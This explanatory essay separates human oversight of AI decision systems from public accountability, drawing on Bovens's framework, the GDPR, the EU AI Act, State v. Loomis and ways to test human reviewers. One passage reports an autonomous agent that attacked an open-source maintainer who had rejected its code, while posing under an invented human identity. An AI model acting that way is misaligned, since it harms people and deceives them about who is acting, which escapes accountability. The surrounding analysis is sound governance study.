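# Human oversight of AI and public accountability: how they differ and how to check for each

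## What human oversight and public accountability each mean

Human oversight and public accountability are two safeguards against harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems that make decisions about people, or that help officials and companies make them. An organisation can have either safeguard without the other. Human oversight means that a person can watch, correct or stop the system while it is in use. Public accountability means that the organisation behind the system must explain and justify its conduct to an outside body, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. That body can question the organisation, judge its conduct and see that consequences follow.

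At a hypothetical benefits agency, an AI system flags claims for possible fraud, and a caseworker must approve each flag before a payment stops. A caseworker approves a flag that is wrong. The claimant loses the payment, assumes the agency had its reasons, and does not appeal. The agency counts the case as a fraud prevented. A person took part in the decision, as the rules require, but no court, auditor or journalist ever learns of the mistake, and nobody at the agency has to explain it.

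### Human oversight

Human oversight means that a person monitors, reviews, overrides or stops an AI system while it is in use. Researchers disagree about how much the term covers. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, limits it to human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision. The standard example is a judge who decides whether to follow a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. Green leaves out broader ways of governing algorithms, such as people's councils and public task forces.

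*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight much more broadly, as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of an AI system sufficiently. It can happen in several layers. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient works in the real-time layer. A system designer who watches for a gradual loss of accuracy over many cases, and eventually retrains the model, works in the systemic layer. A hospital compliance officer who orders retraining based on patient reports works in the compliance layer. Green's definition covers only the radiologist. Even the broader definition does not require any of these people to answer to anyone outside the hospital.

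A human is "in the loop" when a person must act before an AI output takes effect, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, turn this distinction into a causal test by asking whether the process would still produce a decision without the person. If it would not, the person's role is constitutive. If the process continues by default and the person can only stop it or change the result, the role is corrective.

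A person on the loop can intervene at different times. Only a supervisor with a live dashboard can halt a decision as it happens and so help the person whose case is being decided. Someone who reads the logs once a week is too late to halt the decisions recorded there, but can change how the system treats later cases. A person can also set limits before the system runs and revise them based on what it does, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory involvement.

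Whether a person is in the loop also depends on the decision. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that waits for the driver's consent before changing lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency before any driver could react. Similarly, at the benefits agency, a caseworker must approve stopping a payment, but claims that the AI system does not flag are paid without review. Any fraud among them stays hidden unless the agency assigns someone to check a sample. An agency that reports having "a human in the loop" may therefore be describing only one of the system's outputs.

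Being in the loop also doesn't guarantee that a person is paying attention. Baum and Laux call someone an overseer only if they are ready for the task and able to monitor and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case is in the loop but oversees nothing. This is called nominal review, human review that exists on paper but cannot realistically change the outcome. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, despite contrary evidence.

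The same paper classes all oversight as on-the-loop work. Green treats a judge with a risk score as the model of human oversight, but in that paper the judge is a person in the loop who may or may not also be an overseer. Ordinary usage is closer to Green's, since it counts a person who really examines an output before it takes effect as overseeing it. The stricter usage does point to a practical difficulty, because a person who must approve outputs for work to continue may be less detached than a person whose only job is to watch.

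Oversight and accountability usually involve more than one organisation. EU law distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. The benefits agency is a deployer, and the company that sold it the fraud model is the provider. A caseworker can reject a flag, but the agency may need the provider to change the model that raised it.

### Public accountability

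In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Bovens traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to give a count of what they owned, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. The obligation has since reversed, and authorities now owe citizens an account.

"Accountability" has also become a word of praise. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) cites a survey of bills in the US Congress between 2001 and 2006, which found 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term with the word in their titles. Most of them hardly used it again, let alone defined it. In this sense accountability is a virtue, and people disagree about what it requires. Bovens separates it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can call an official or organisation to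 account. The mechanism is much easier to check for, because we can find out whether a court may hear a complaint against an agency, whereas people can argue endlessly about whether the agency behaves responsibly.

Bovens's definition of the mechanism has seven elements, and a relationship must have all of them to qualify:

1. An actor stands in a relationship to a forum. The actor is the person or organisation that owes the account, and the forum is the body to which the actor owes it, such as a court, regulator, parliament, auditor or ombudsman.
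2. The actor has an obligation to come forward. The obligation can rest on law, on custom or on the actor's own undertaking, but an actor that feels free to give any account it likes, or none, does not meet the condition.
3. The actor must explain and justify. Figures on performance are a start. After a failure the forum will usually want reasons too, and propaganda does not count.
4. The account concerns the actor's own conduct. For the benefits agency this includes buying the AI system, setting the level of suspicion at which it flags a claim, and staffing the review, as well as each decision to stop a payment.
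5. The forum can pose questions, both about whether the information is adequate and about whether the conduct was legitimate.
6. The forum can pass judgement. It may approve an annual account, denounce a policy or publicly condemn an agency.
7. The actor may face consequences.

Research on AI still relies on this definition, but AI agents make its first element harder to meet, because an account needs somebody capable of giving it. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) compare being accountable with being a company director. Institutions give the position to somebody they expect to be able to justify conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences, and an AI system lacks those capacities. Their test case involves OpenClaw, open-source software for agents that carry out long tasks with little human direction. One such agent attacked the maintainer of an open-source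 project who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity and its human operator could not be identified, so although the maintainer had been harmed, there was no actor a forum could summon.

Accountability is public when the forum is outside the organisation. Bovens's general definition also allows a superior to be the forum, as when managers in most public bodies call their staff to account, but he treats that as internal accountability. External forums vary widely in strength. Courts have formal authority to make an agency answer, and they judge it by detailed legal standards. Most ombudsmen and audit offices have few powers to enforce compliance, but agencies know that these bodies generally report to a minister or parliament. Interest groups and people affected by a decision can often do little more than ask for an explanation.

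Bovens left open whether people in that last position form a forum, since such groups often have no way to judge or impose sanctions. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) takes the more generous view that they can. It analyses 43 disputes in which affected people, workers, campaigners and sometimes regulators made demands about AI systems, and the organisations responsible accepted the demands, resisted them or found a way round them. British students, for example, forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that graded their A-levels, the school-leaving examinations. Protest can produce consequences, but it is much less reliable at producing an obligation to answer, and a small number of wrongly accused benefit claimants could not count on it.

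Openness alone does not satisfy the definition either. Bovens regards freedom of information as a very important precondition, because a forum needs information to assess, but publishing material does not ensure that any specific forum will scrutinise it. *LAAF* (2026), a review of accountability for applications built on language models, calls transparency without accountability "publication without consequence". *Accountability Capture* (2025), a study of record-keeping for algorithms, follows Bovens's model and likewise treats internal records as support for accountability where they help somebody give an account to a forum. If the benefits agency published a full technical description of its fraud model on its website, and no regulator, court or committee examined it, the agency would be transparent without having answered to anyone.

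Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the seventh element, the possibility of sanctions. Some hold that reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who insist on possible sanctions, because without them the actor merely provides information and commits itself to nothing. Sanctions need only be possible, so a forum that hears an account and approves of it has still held the actor to account. He prefers the word "consequences" because many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anybody but still secure redress effectively, and because forums can also reward. A consequence may be a fine, a minister's resignation or the ruin of a public career. Someone other than the forum may bring it about, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

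This breadth is a problem because almost any organisation can claim that it faces consequences if bad publicity counts as one. The claim means little until the organisation can name the body that would impose the consequences, or at least set them in motion.

### Disclosure, audit and redress

Three familiar remedies for the harms of AI each supply part of this mechanism.

Disclosure means giving the public, affected people or a forum information about a system and its use. It contributes to explanation, the third element. If a law requires an organisation to disclose to a particular regulator, the obligation and the forum are also present. Disclosure alone does not bring questions, judgement or consequences.

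An audit is a systematic check of a system or organisation against stated criteria by someone who did not build or run it. Auditors pose questions and reach a judgement, which are the fifth and sixth elements, but they can seldom enforce what they recommend. Whether an audit holds an agency to account also depends on who receives the result. A national audit office that reports to parliament is a forum. If a consultant reports in confidence to the agency's own managers, the agency has given no account to anyone outside, even if the work is careful and useful.

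Redress means correcting a wrong decision and remedying the harm it caused. It is a consequence, the seventh element. When a court orders redress, it follows from a judgement, but an agency can also provide it without giving any account of its decision. Suppose the claimant does complain, and the agency restores the payment the next day with a form letter. The agency has not explained why the model flagged the claim or why the caseworker agreed, and the next claimant in similar circumstances may suffer the same error.

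### How the two compare

Bovens distinguishes accountability from control. Control means having power over conduct, and it includes orders, financial incentives and laws. Accountability is the form of control that makes an actor explain and justify its conduct to a forum. Human oversight of an AI system is control without that procedure. For example, a caseworker who rejects a system's flag changes the outcome without anyone having to justify their conduct.

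| | Human oversight | Public accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A reviewer, operator or supervisor, usually inside the organisation that uses the system | An outside forum, which calls the organisation to account |
| When | While the system is in use, often before an output takes effect | Mostly afterwards, although the prospect of having to answer can change conduct beforehand |
| Over what | Usually one output at a time; on wider definitions, the system's behaviour over many cases | The organisation's conduct, from the choice of the system to the handling of its errors |
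| Answerable to whom | The reviewer answers to a manager | The organisation answers to a court, regulator, parliament, auditor or ombudsman |
| With what result | The output stands, changes or never takes effect | A judgement, and possibly redress, a penalty or a change of policy |

The benefits agency has human oversight but lacks public accountability. A person approves every flag, but no outside body is told how many flags were wrong. The law may well give claimants a right of appeal, but a court can judge only the cases brought to it, and claimants who do not know that software raised the suspicion have little reason to appeal.

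Public accountability can also exist without human oversight. Suppose a camera measures a car's speed, software reads the number plate, and a fine goes out without any official looking at it. Nobody oversaw that decision, but in the Netherlands the recipient of a traffic fine can still appeal to the public prosecutor and, if that fails, to the Subdistrict Court within six weeks, according to *Do you disagree with the Public Prosecutor's decision?*, guidance from CJIB, the national fines agency. The court is a forum in the full sense, since it can question the evidence, judge it and cancel the fine. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice examined this appeal route in the case of a Polish citizen with a Dutch traffic fine and found it in line with EU rules on enforcing fines across borders, according to Wahl's *CJEU*.

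Decisions of this type are common in the Netherlands. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026), in *Netherlands*, report that bodies that must issue many decisions, such as the tax administration, use rule-based processes with no human in the loop. Someone who receives an individual decision can challenge it in the administrative courts. But the authority's choice to use an algorithm is not legally a decision, so anyone who objects to the system itself has to go to the civil courts. A forum that can correct a single result may therefore have no power over the system that produced it.

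An organisation can also have both safeguards and still make many mistakes. Dutch municipalities use camera cars to check parked vehicles. The data protection authority's report on the practice, *Inzet van scanautos voor parkeerhandhaving*, covers human assessment before a fine is issued and objection and appeal afterwards. The authority nonetheless calculates that one in ten of the fines is unjustified, according to DutchNews' *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026). Reviewers and appeal bodies deal with one fine at a time, and a regulator had to calculate the overall rate.

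A member of the Dutch lower house then asked the government, in written questions, whether citizens too often have to prove a mistake that the government made, and whether such a high error rate makes human checks beforehand necessary (Tweede Kamer, 2026). Here a forum pressed for more oversight by using its power to ask questions, which is one way the two safeguards can support each other.

### Whether oversight is itself a form of accountability

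Some legal scholars regard human oversight as an accountability mechanism in its own right. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) sets out the argument that an AI system has no legal personality, cannot compensate a victim, and is not deterred by the threat of liability. If the law puts a person in charge of overseeing the system, that person can bear responsibility when it causes harm. The paper gives the example of a health professional who reviews and confirms an AI system's diagnosis, and can answer for it if the patient later suffers.

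In large organisations, so many people contribute to a decision that outside bodies such as courts and ombudsmen struggle to establish who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A record of which official approved which case makes this easier to establish.

Applying the seven elements to the caseworker makes the claim look weaker. Giving the caseworker the task supplies an identifiable actor, which is half of the first element, but no forum outside the agency. The caseworker has an obligation to answer, but owes it to a manager. There is an explanation or justification only if reviewers must write down their reasons, because a click on "approve" contains none. The conduct in question is one approval, while other people took the decisions that made the error likely, such as which model to use and how many cases to give each reviewer. The manager can pose questions, pass judgement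 and impose discipline, so the last three elements may be present inside the agency. This is internal accountability for one employee, and the agency itself has not explained anything to anyone.

The medical example seems more persuasive because doctors already answer to an outside forum. Bovens describes disciplinary tribunals that try to establish how far an individual physician's performance met professional standards. A doctor who oversees an AI diagnosis therefore answers to such a tribunal, while a caseworker who oversees a fraud flag answers to a line manager. The dispute is about whether the overseer answers to an outside forum, which assigning someone the oversight task does not create.

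Corrêa and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act does not directly regulate liability. They also warn that it divides oversight duties among provider, deployer and individual overseers in a way that may not match what each can do, so the wrong party may be held accountable. They call the individual overseers "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain" and argue that the deployer should define the task and be accountable for it. This comes close to saying that the organisation, not the reviewer, owes the account.

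Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue the opposite: oversight is a control that the organisation must put in place, and accountability under data protection law stays with the organisation whatever the reviewer approves. Their example is a lender whose AI agent proposes freezing certain customers' accounts. A reviewer goes through some three hundred proposals a day, which leaves about a minute and a half for each in an eight-hour shift. They present their view as a proposition, not settled law, and note that no court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation that delegates work to an AI agent and the person who reviews the agent's proposals. Green goes further and warns that oversight rules can help agencies and vendors escape accountability.

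## What the law requires when a human is involved

A law that mentions a human reviewer may create human oversight, public accountability, both or neither. To tell which, a reader can ask of each duty who must perform it, who receives the result, and what the recipient can do with it. "The agency must assign a trained caseworker to every flag" is an oversight duty, because it gives the caseworker power over an output and requires no report outside the agency. "The agency must report its wrongly stopped payments to the regulator each year" is an accountability duty, because the agency must account for its errors to an outside body. If the regulator can neither question the figures nor act on them, the duty is only disclosure.

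A law's scope clause also needs checking, because many laws cover only decisions that a machine makes alone. Under such a law, an organisation that adds a human reviewer may free itself from the law's other duties.

### Three ways to write a person into a rule

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in American criminal justice and in one county's child welfare service.

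Twenty of the documents, all legislation, restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Twelve of these laws give people a right to have a human review the decision afterwards. That right helps only people who know about it and can use it, and the decision may already have hurt them by the time they do.

Fourteen documents, including all ten on risk scores, stress human discretion, meaning that an official must be free to depart from the algorithm. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, expected few unintended harms from its child welfare tool because its workers were willing to use their discretion. However, an official who is free to depart from the score but never does so still complies with the rule.

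The remaining seven demand "meaningful" human input, to rule out reviewers who merely rubber-stamp, but none defines the word precisely. Green finds three recurring conditions: the reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree, must understand how the algorithm works, and must weigh all the relevant information without relying on the algorithm's output. An outsider can check a reviewer's authority from job descriptions and software permissions, but it is much harder to establish from documents whether the reviewer weighs the evidence.

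### How adding a person can remove protection

The best-known law of the "solely" type is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

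On a literal reading, none of these protections apply once a person takes part in the decision. Green warns that Article 22 may therefore encourage organisations to add nominal review. The benefits agency could say that its caseworkers, not its AI system, stop payments, and that claimants have no rights under Article 22. European data protection regulators have tried to prevent this with guidance that says oversight must be more than "a token gesture". But many public bodies can avoid the ban without adding any review. Green points out that in criminal justice and child welfare, a person usually makes the final decision already, so a ban on solely automated decisions does not cover the algorithms that cause most public concern.

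In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid with its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the banks made the decisions, not SCHUFA. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

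The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it. A narrower reading would have left a gap in protection, because the applicant could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how the score worked, and not from SCHUFA, which did. Involving a bank employee therefore does not take a score outside Article 22 if the bank's decision depends heavily on the score.

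The court did not specify how strong the reliance must be. The case also concerned a score that one company passed to another, so the judgment's effect on an organisation that both runs the model and employs the reviewer is less certain, though the reasoning seems to apply there too. If caseworkers at the benefits agency approve nearly every flag, a claimant could argue that the flag was the decision. The share of flags that caseworkers reject would then be important evidence, and an agency that never recorded it would have little to show the court.

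The United Kingdom put the test for the reviewer into legislation with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, and anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act does not specify how much time or information a reviewer needs, but it lets the government make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

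A token reviewer no longer changes a decision's legal status in the UK, but the same Act relaxed the restriction on decisions made without a real reviewer. Organisations can now make significant decisions by machine alone on most legal grounds, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

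### The oversight and accountability duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, whether or not a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists certain systems that control access to essential public services as high-risk. The benefits agency's fraud model would very probably qualify, because the agency uses it to help decide who keeps a benefit.

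Article 14 is an oversight duty, and it falls on the provider. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* sets out, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. An overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
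- interrupt the system and bring it safely to a halt

Before a deployer acts on a match from remote biometric identification, two competent people must also confirm it separately, although the law may waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

These are all things an overseer must be able to do, so a provider can meet Article 14 even if no caseworker at the agency ever uses the system's override button. Remaining "aware" of automation bias is also a modest demand, since a reviewer can know about the bias and still act on it.

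As worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. The deployer can still organise its own resources, so the agency decides how many flags each caseworker handles in a day. Other duties in the article provide information that can be used for accountability. In the European Commission's *Article 26* summary, these include keeping logs for at least six months, reporting risks and incidents to providers and authorities, and informing people subject to AI-assisted decisions.

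Article 27 comes closer to full accountability. Before first use, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the assessment must include the intended use, the people affected, the human oversight measures and the plan for dealing with any harm. The deployer must then notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the act. So the agency has to describe its caseworkers' role, and the risks that make it necessary, to an outside body, though it does not need that body's approval to begin. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum and that member states may demand more rigorous scrutiny before use.

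Article 49 creates a disclosure duty by requiring registration in an EU database. A public authority has to register its use of a high-risk system, and the entry includes a summary of its impact assessment. The public can read most of the database, but entries on policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section.

Articles 85 and 86 give rights to people outside the organisation. Under Article 85, anyone who believes that somebody has broken the act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a ruling or compensation. Article 86 covers people who consider that a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, they can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of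 the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

The right in Article 86 covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, so it still applies when a caseworker approves the decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR, read literally, does not. The Article 86 right applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc expects it to have limited practical effect because the GDPR overshadows it.

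Under Article 99, a deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. This fine does not apply to breaches of Articles 27 and 86, so penalties for those depend largely on national rules. Each member state also decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a public agency could face no fine for a breach that could cost a private company millions.

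| Article of the AI Act | Main duty or right | Kind of safeguard | General application date for Annex III systems | Reworded in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider makes oversight possible | Oversight | 2 December 2027 | No |
| 26 | Deployer assigns competent overseers, keeps logs and informs people | Oversight, with some disclosure | 2 December 2027 | No |
| 27 | Public deployer assesses effects on rights and notifies a regulator | Accountability | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
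| 49 | Provider and public deployer register | Disclosure | 2 August 2026 | No, but a related annex changed |
| 85 | Anyone may complain to a regulator | Accountability | 2 August 2026 | No |
| 86 | Affected person may demand an explanation | Accountability | 2 August 2026 | No |
| 99 | Authorities may impose penalties | Accountability | 2 August 2025 | Yes |

### What the EU postponed in 2026

The dates in the table reflect the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed three sections of the AI Act: the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. Their start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety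 law covers. Legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

If the fraud model is already in service when the new date arrives, the duties for high-risk systems apply only once its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A claimant whose payment the agency stops in 2029 might therefore not be protected by Articles 14, 26 or 27.

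Some of the act's requirements already apply despite the delay. Eight of its prohibitions, including the ban on social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not suspend duties already in force. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have also had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

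It is less clear whether Articles 49 and 86 apply yet. They are outside the postponed sections, so formally they have applied since 2 August 2026. But both depend on a system being high-risk, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed. If a claimant demands an explanation from the benefits agency today, the agency could reply that its model is not yet legally high-risk, and the Omnibus does not settle whether that reply would be correct.

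The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14, 26, 49, 85 and 86. It changed Article 27 to let deployers reuse parts of a data protection assessment, with a questionnaire template from the EU's AI Office. It also changed Article 99 to expressly let member states provide for administrative fines, and lowered the maximum fines for some mid-sized companies.

A smaller change, in Annex VIII, matters more for public accountability. A provider that concludes its system is not high-risk, even though Annex III lists the system's use, must still register it. The Omnibus describes such registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but the provider no longer has to summarise its reasons in the entry. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment. The public can see that the provider claimed an exemption and on which condition, but not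 why it thought the condition applied.

### Canada and the American states

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal agencies, avoids the problem with "solely" because it covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Green reports that, for decisions with a high or very high impact, it requires a human to intervene at specific points and make the final decision. For accountability, agencies must also complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the results, give reasons for decisions, and tell people how to challenge them. The Treasury Board oversees compliance, but it is part of the government, so it is not an outside forum.

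Washington State requires "meaningful human review" when state or local agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, define human involvement more fully. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

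A Californian business whose reviewer meets this standard is exempt from the special duties to give notice, offer an opt-out and explain the system's use. This creates an incentive similar to the one in Article 22, but the business benefits only if its reviewer is competent. The regulations do not cover government agencies. The Wisconsin and Indiana supreme courts have set rules for one important public use, risk scores in criminal sentencing, and both relied on the sentencing judge's discretion.

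### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in the Wisconsin case said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten by comparing the defendant to a group of people with similar histories. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales.

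The report warned that the scores were not intended to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the trial judge nonetheless told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled six years in confinement and five under supervision.

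Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret, so he could not check how it weighed the facts about him. He also objected that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took gender into account. An expert witness testified that the trial court did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin. The trial judge replied that the score had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it.

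The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis 7–0, with two concurring opinions, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). On secrecy, the court compared his case with earlier ones in which a judge had relied on information the defendant never saw. Loomis, by contrast, had seen the same report as the judge. He could check the 21 questions and answers it listed about his criminal history and offer other evidence that the scores were wrong. He could not examine the formula, but the court did not think due process required that.

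The court acknowledged conflicting evidence on the accuracy of COMPAS. A New York study had found its recidivism scale satisfactory, while a 2007 review for California's prison department had found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A later Californian study was more favourable. Wisconsin's corrections department had chosen COMPAS as the statewide tool in 2012, but the state had not completed a validation study of its own population.

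The court responded to these doubts by restricting how judges could use the score. Judges could not use it to decide whether someone went to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender could live safely under supervision in the community. They also had to explain the independent factors that supported their decision. Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* describes the written warnings that had to accompany each score, which covered the tool's secrecy, its lack of validation in Wisconsin, and studies questioning whether it disproportionately rated black offenders as high-risk. The court let the sentence stand because the trial judge had given other reasons for refusing probation.

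Green accuses the court of circular reasoning, and the judgment gives this some support. The court defends risk scores partly on the ground that judges have too often relied on intuition, and it calls concern about such ad hoc decisions "justified". Yet it also relies on the judge's discretion to keep the score's weaknesses in check, so the score and the judge are each meant to correct the other. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, also argues that the court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process.

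In the court's defense, two imperfect sources can correct each other if they make different mistakes, and a judge may know things about a defendant that a questionnaire misses. Excluding the score would have left judges with their intuition, which already worried the court and which nobody had validated either. The court was also deciding a narrow question, whether Loomis had proved by clear and convincing evidence that the trial judge relied on something improper. The judge had stated other grounds for the sentence.

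The answer is less convincing on the facts of the case. According to Northpointe's own guide, the scores depend largely on criminal history, and the report's questions covered earlier failures on parole and probation. The trial judge cited Loomis's record under supervision as a separate reason for refusing probation. The score and the judge's separate reason therefore rested partly on the same facts, so the agreement between them was weak corroboration. The judge could not see how much weight COMPAS gave to those facts, and so could not correct for the overlap. Experiments are needed to show whether judges and other reviewers can spot a bad score at all, and the court cited none.

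Human oversight was stronger here than at the benefits agency, because the judge had full authority to disregard the score and gave reasons in open court. An appeal court examined those reasons, which provided some public accountability, but only for the judge's conduct. Northpointe did not have to reveal its method, and the corrections department did not have to justify using a tool it had not validated for Wisconsin. The court required a warning to judges that the validation study was missing, but did not require anyone to carry it out.

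## Testing whether a human reviewer can correct errors

An organisation can only find out whether its reviewers spot bad outputs by testing them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, warns that adding a person to an automated decision does not by itself improve the outcome. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare loose use of the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly their products are. They advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask what effect the person has on decisions and whether there is evidence of it.

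### What a reviewer needs, and how to measure it

A reviewer needs enough time, information that does not come from the system, competence, authority to change the outcome, and protection from being penalized for using that authority. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that review can continue in name even when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. An outsider can ask for at least one measurement of each of the five conditions.

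| Condition | What to measure | Warning sign at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes per case, including the shortest reviews as well as the average | Caseworkers approve most flags in under a minute |
| Independent information | Share of cases in which the reviewer consulted a source other than the system | Caseworkers rarely open the claimant's file |
| Competence | Share of deliberately planted errors caught; outcomes of overridden cases | Caseworkers approve most of the planted errors |
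| Authority | Override rate, and how often a manager reverses an override | Managers reinstate most of the flags that caseworkers reject |
| Freedom from penalty | Effect of overrides on workload, targets and appraisals | Rejecting a flag takes a page of reasons, and approving it takes one click |

The number of reviewers gives a rough check on how long each review can take, even if the agency has never timed one. The benefits agency's AI system raises 20,000 fraud flags a year. Reviewing each flag for half an hour would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time caseworkers. One person could review them all, with time left over, by spending three minutes on each. An agency that employs only one reviewer therefore can't credibly promise careful review.

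Reviewers need independent information because those who have only the system's input data will tend to repeat its mistakes. Suppose the system flags a claimant because a database still lists a job she left last year. A caseworker who checks the flag against that database will find that it matches, but a payslip or a phone call to the claimant could expose the error.

The agency can measure caseworkers' competence by planting errors. It mixes old cases in which investigators established that the flag was wrong into the day's work, and counts how many of those flags the caseworkers reject. It must intercept the decisions on planted cases so that no real payment stops. The planted cases should resemble real errors and be about as common, because obvious mistakes would inflate the catch rate. If caseworkers catch 80 of 200 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 40 per cent, with a margin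 of error of about seven percentage points.

Caseworkers can face informal penalties for overriding the system. If they clear a flagged claimant who later proves to be a fraudster, they are personally responsible for the mistake, but if they uphold a wrong flag, they can say they followed the system. They can learn that upholding a wrong flag is the safer error for them even if no rule forbids overrides.

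### Why an override rate proves little by itself

The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers reject. It is often the easiest figure to obtain, since the software can usually record it. At the benefits agency, 6,000 of the 20,000 flags are wrong. Caseworkers clear 40 per cent of the wrong flags and 5 per cent of the 14,000 correct ones.

| | Wrong flags | Correct flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
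| Caseworker clears the claimant | 2,400 | 700 | 3,100 |
| Caseworker upholds the flag | 3,600 | 13,300 | 16,900 |
| Total | 6,000 | 14,000 | 20,000 |

The override rate is 3,100 out of 20,000, or 15.5 per cent. Caseworkers who cleared 15.5 per cent of flags at random, without reading them, would have the same override rate, although their review would be worthless. They would clear about 930 of the wrong flags and 2,170 of the correct ones, and 5,070 wrong accusations would stand.

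A low override rate is just as ambiguous. If only 2 per cent of flags were wrong, perfect reviewers would override only 2 per cent. But if other checks have found that many outputs are wrong, a rate close to zero is strong evidence that reviewers are letting errors through.

The agency has to recheck some of the flags that caseworkers upheld, as well as follow up the ones they overrode. Following up the overrides would show that caseworkers were right in 2,400 of 3,100 cases, or 77 per cent, but it would miss all 3,600 wrong accusations, which are among the upheld flags. In a random sample of 500 upheld flags, the agency should expect to find a little over 100 wrong ones.

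### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

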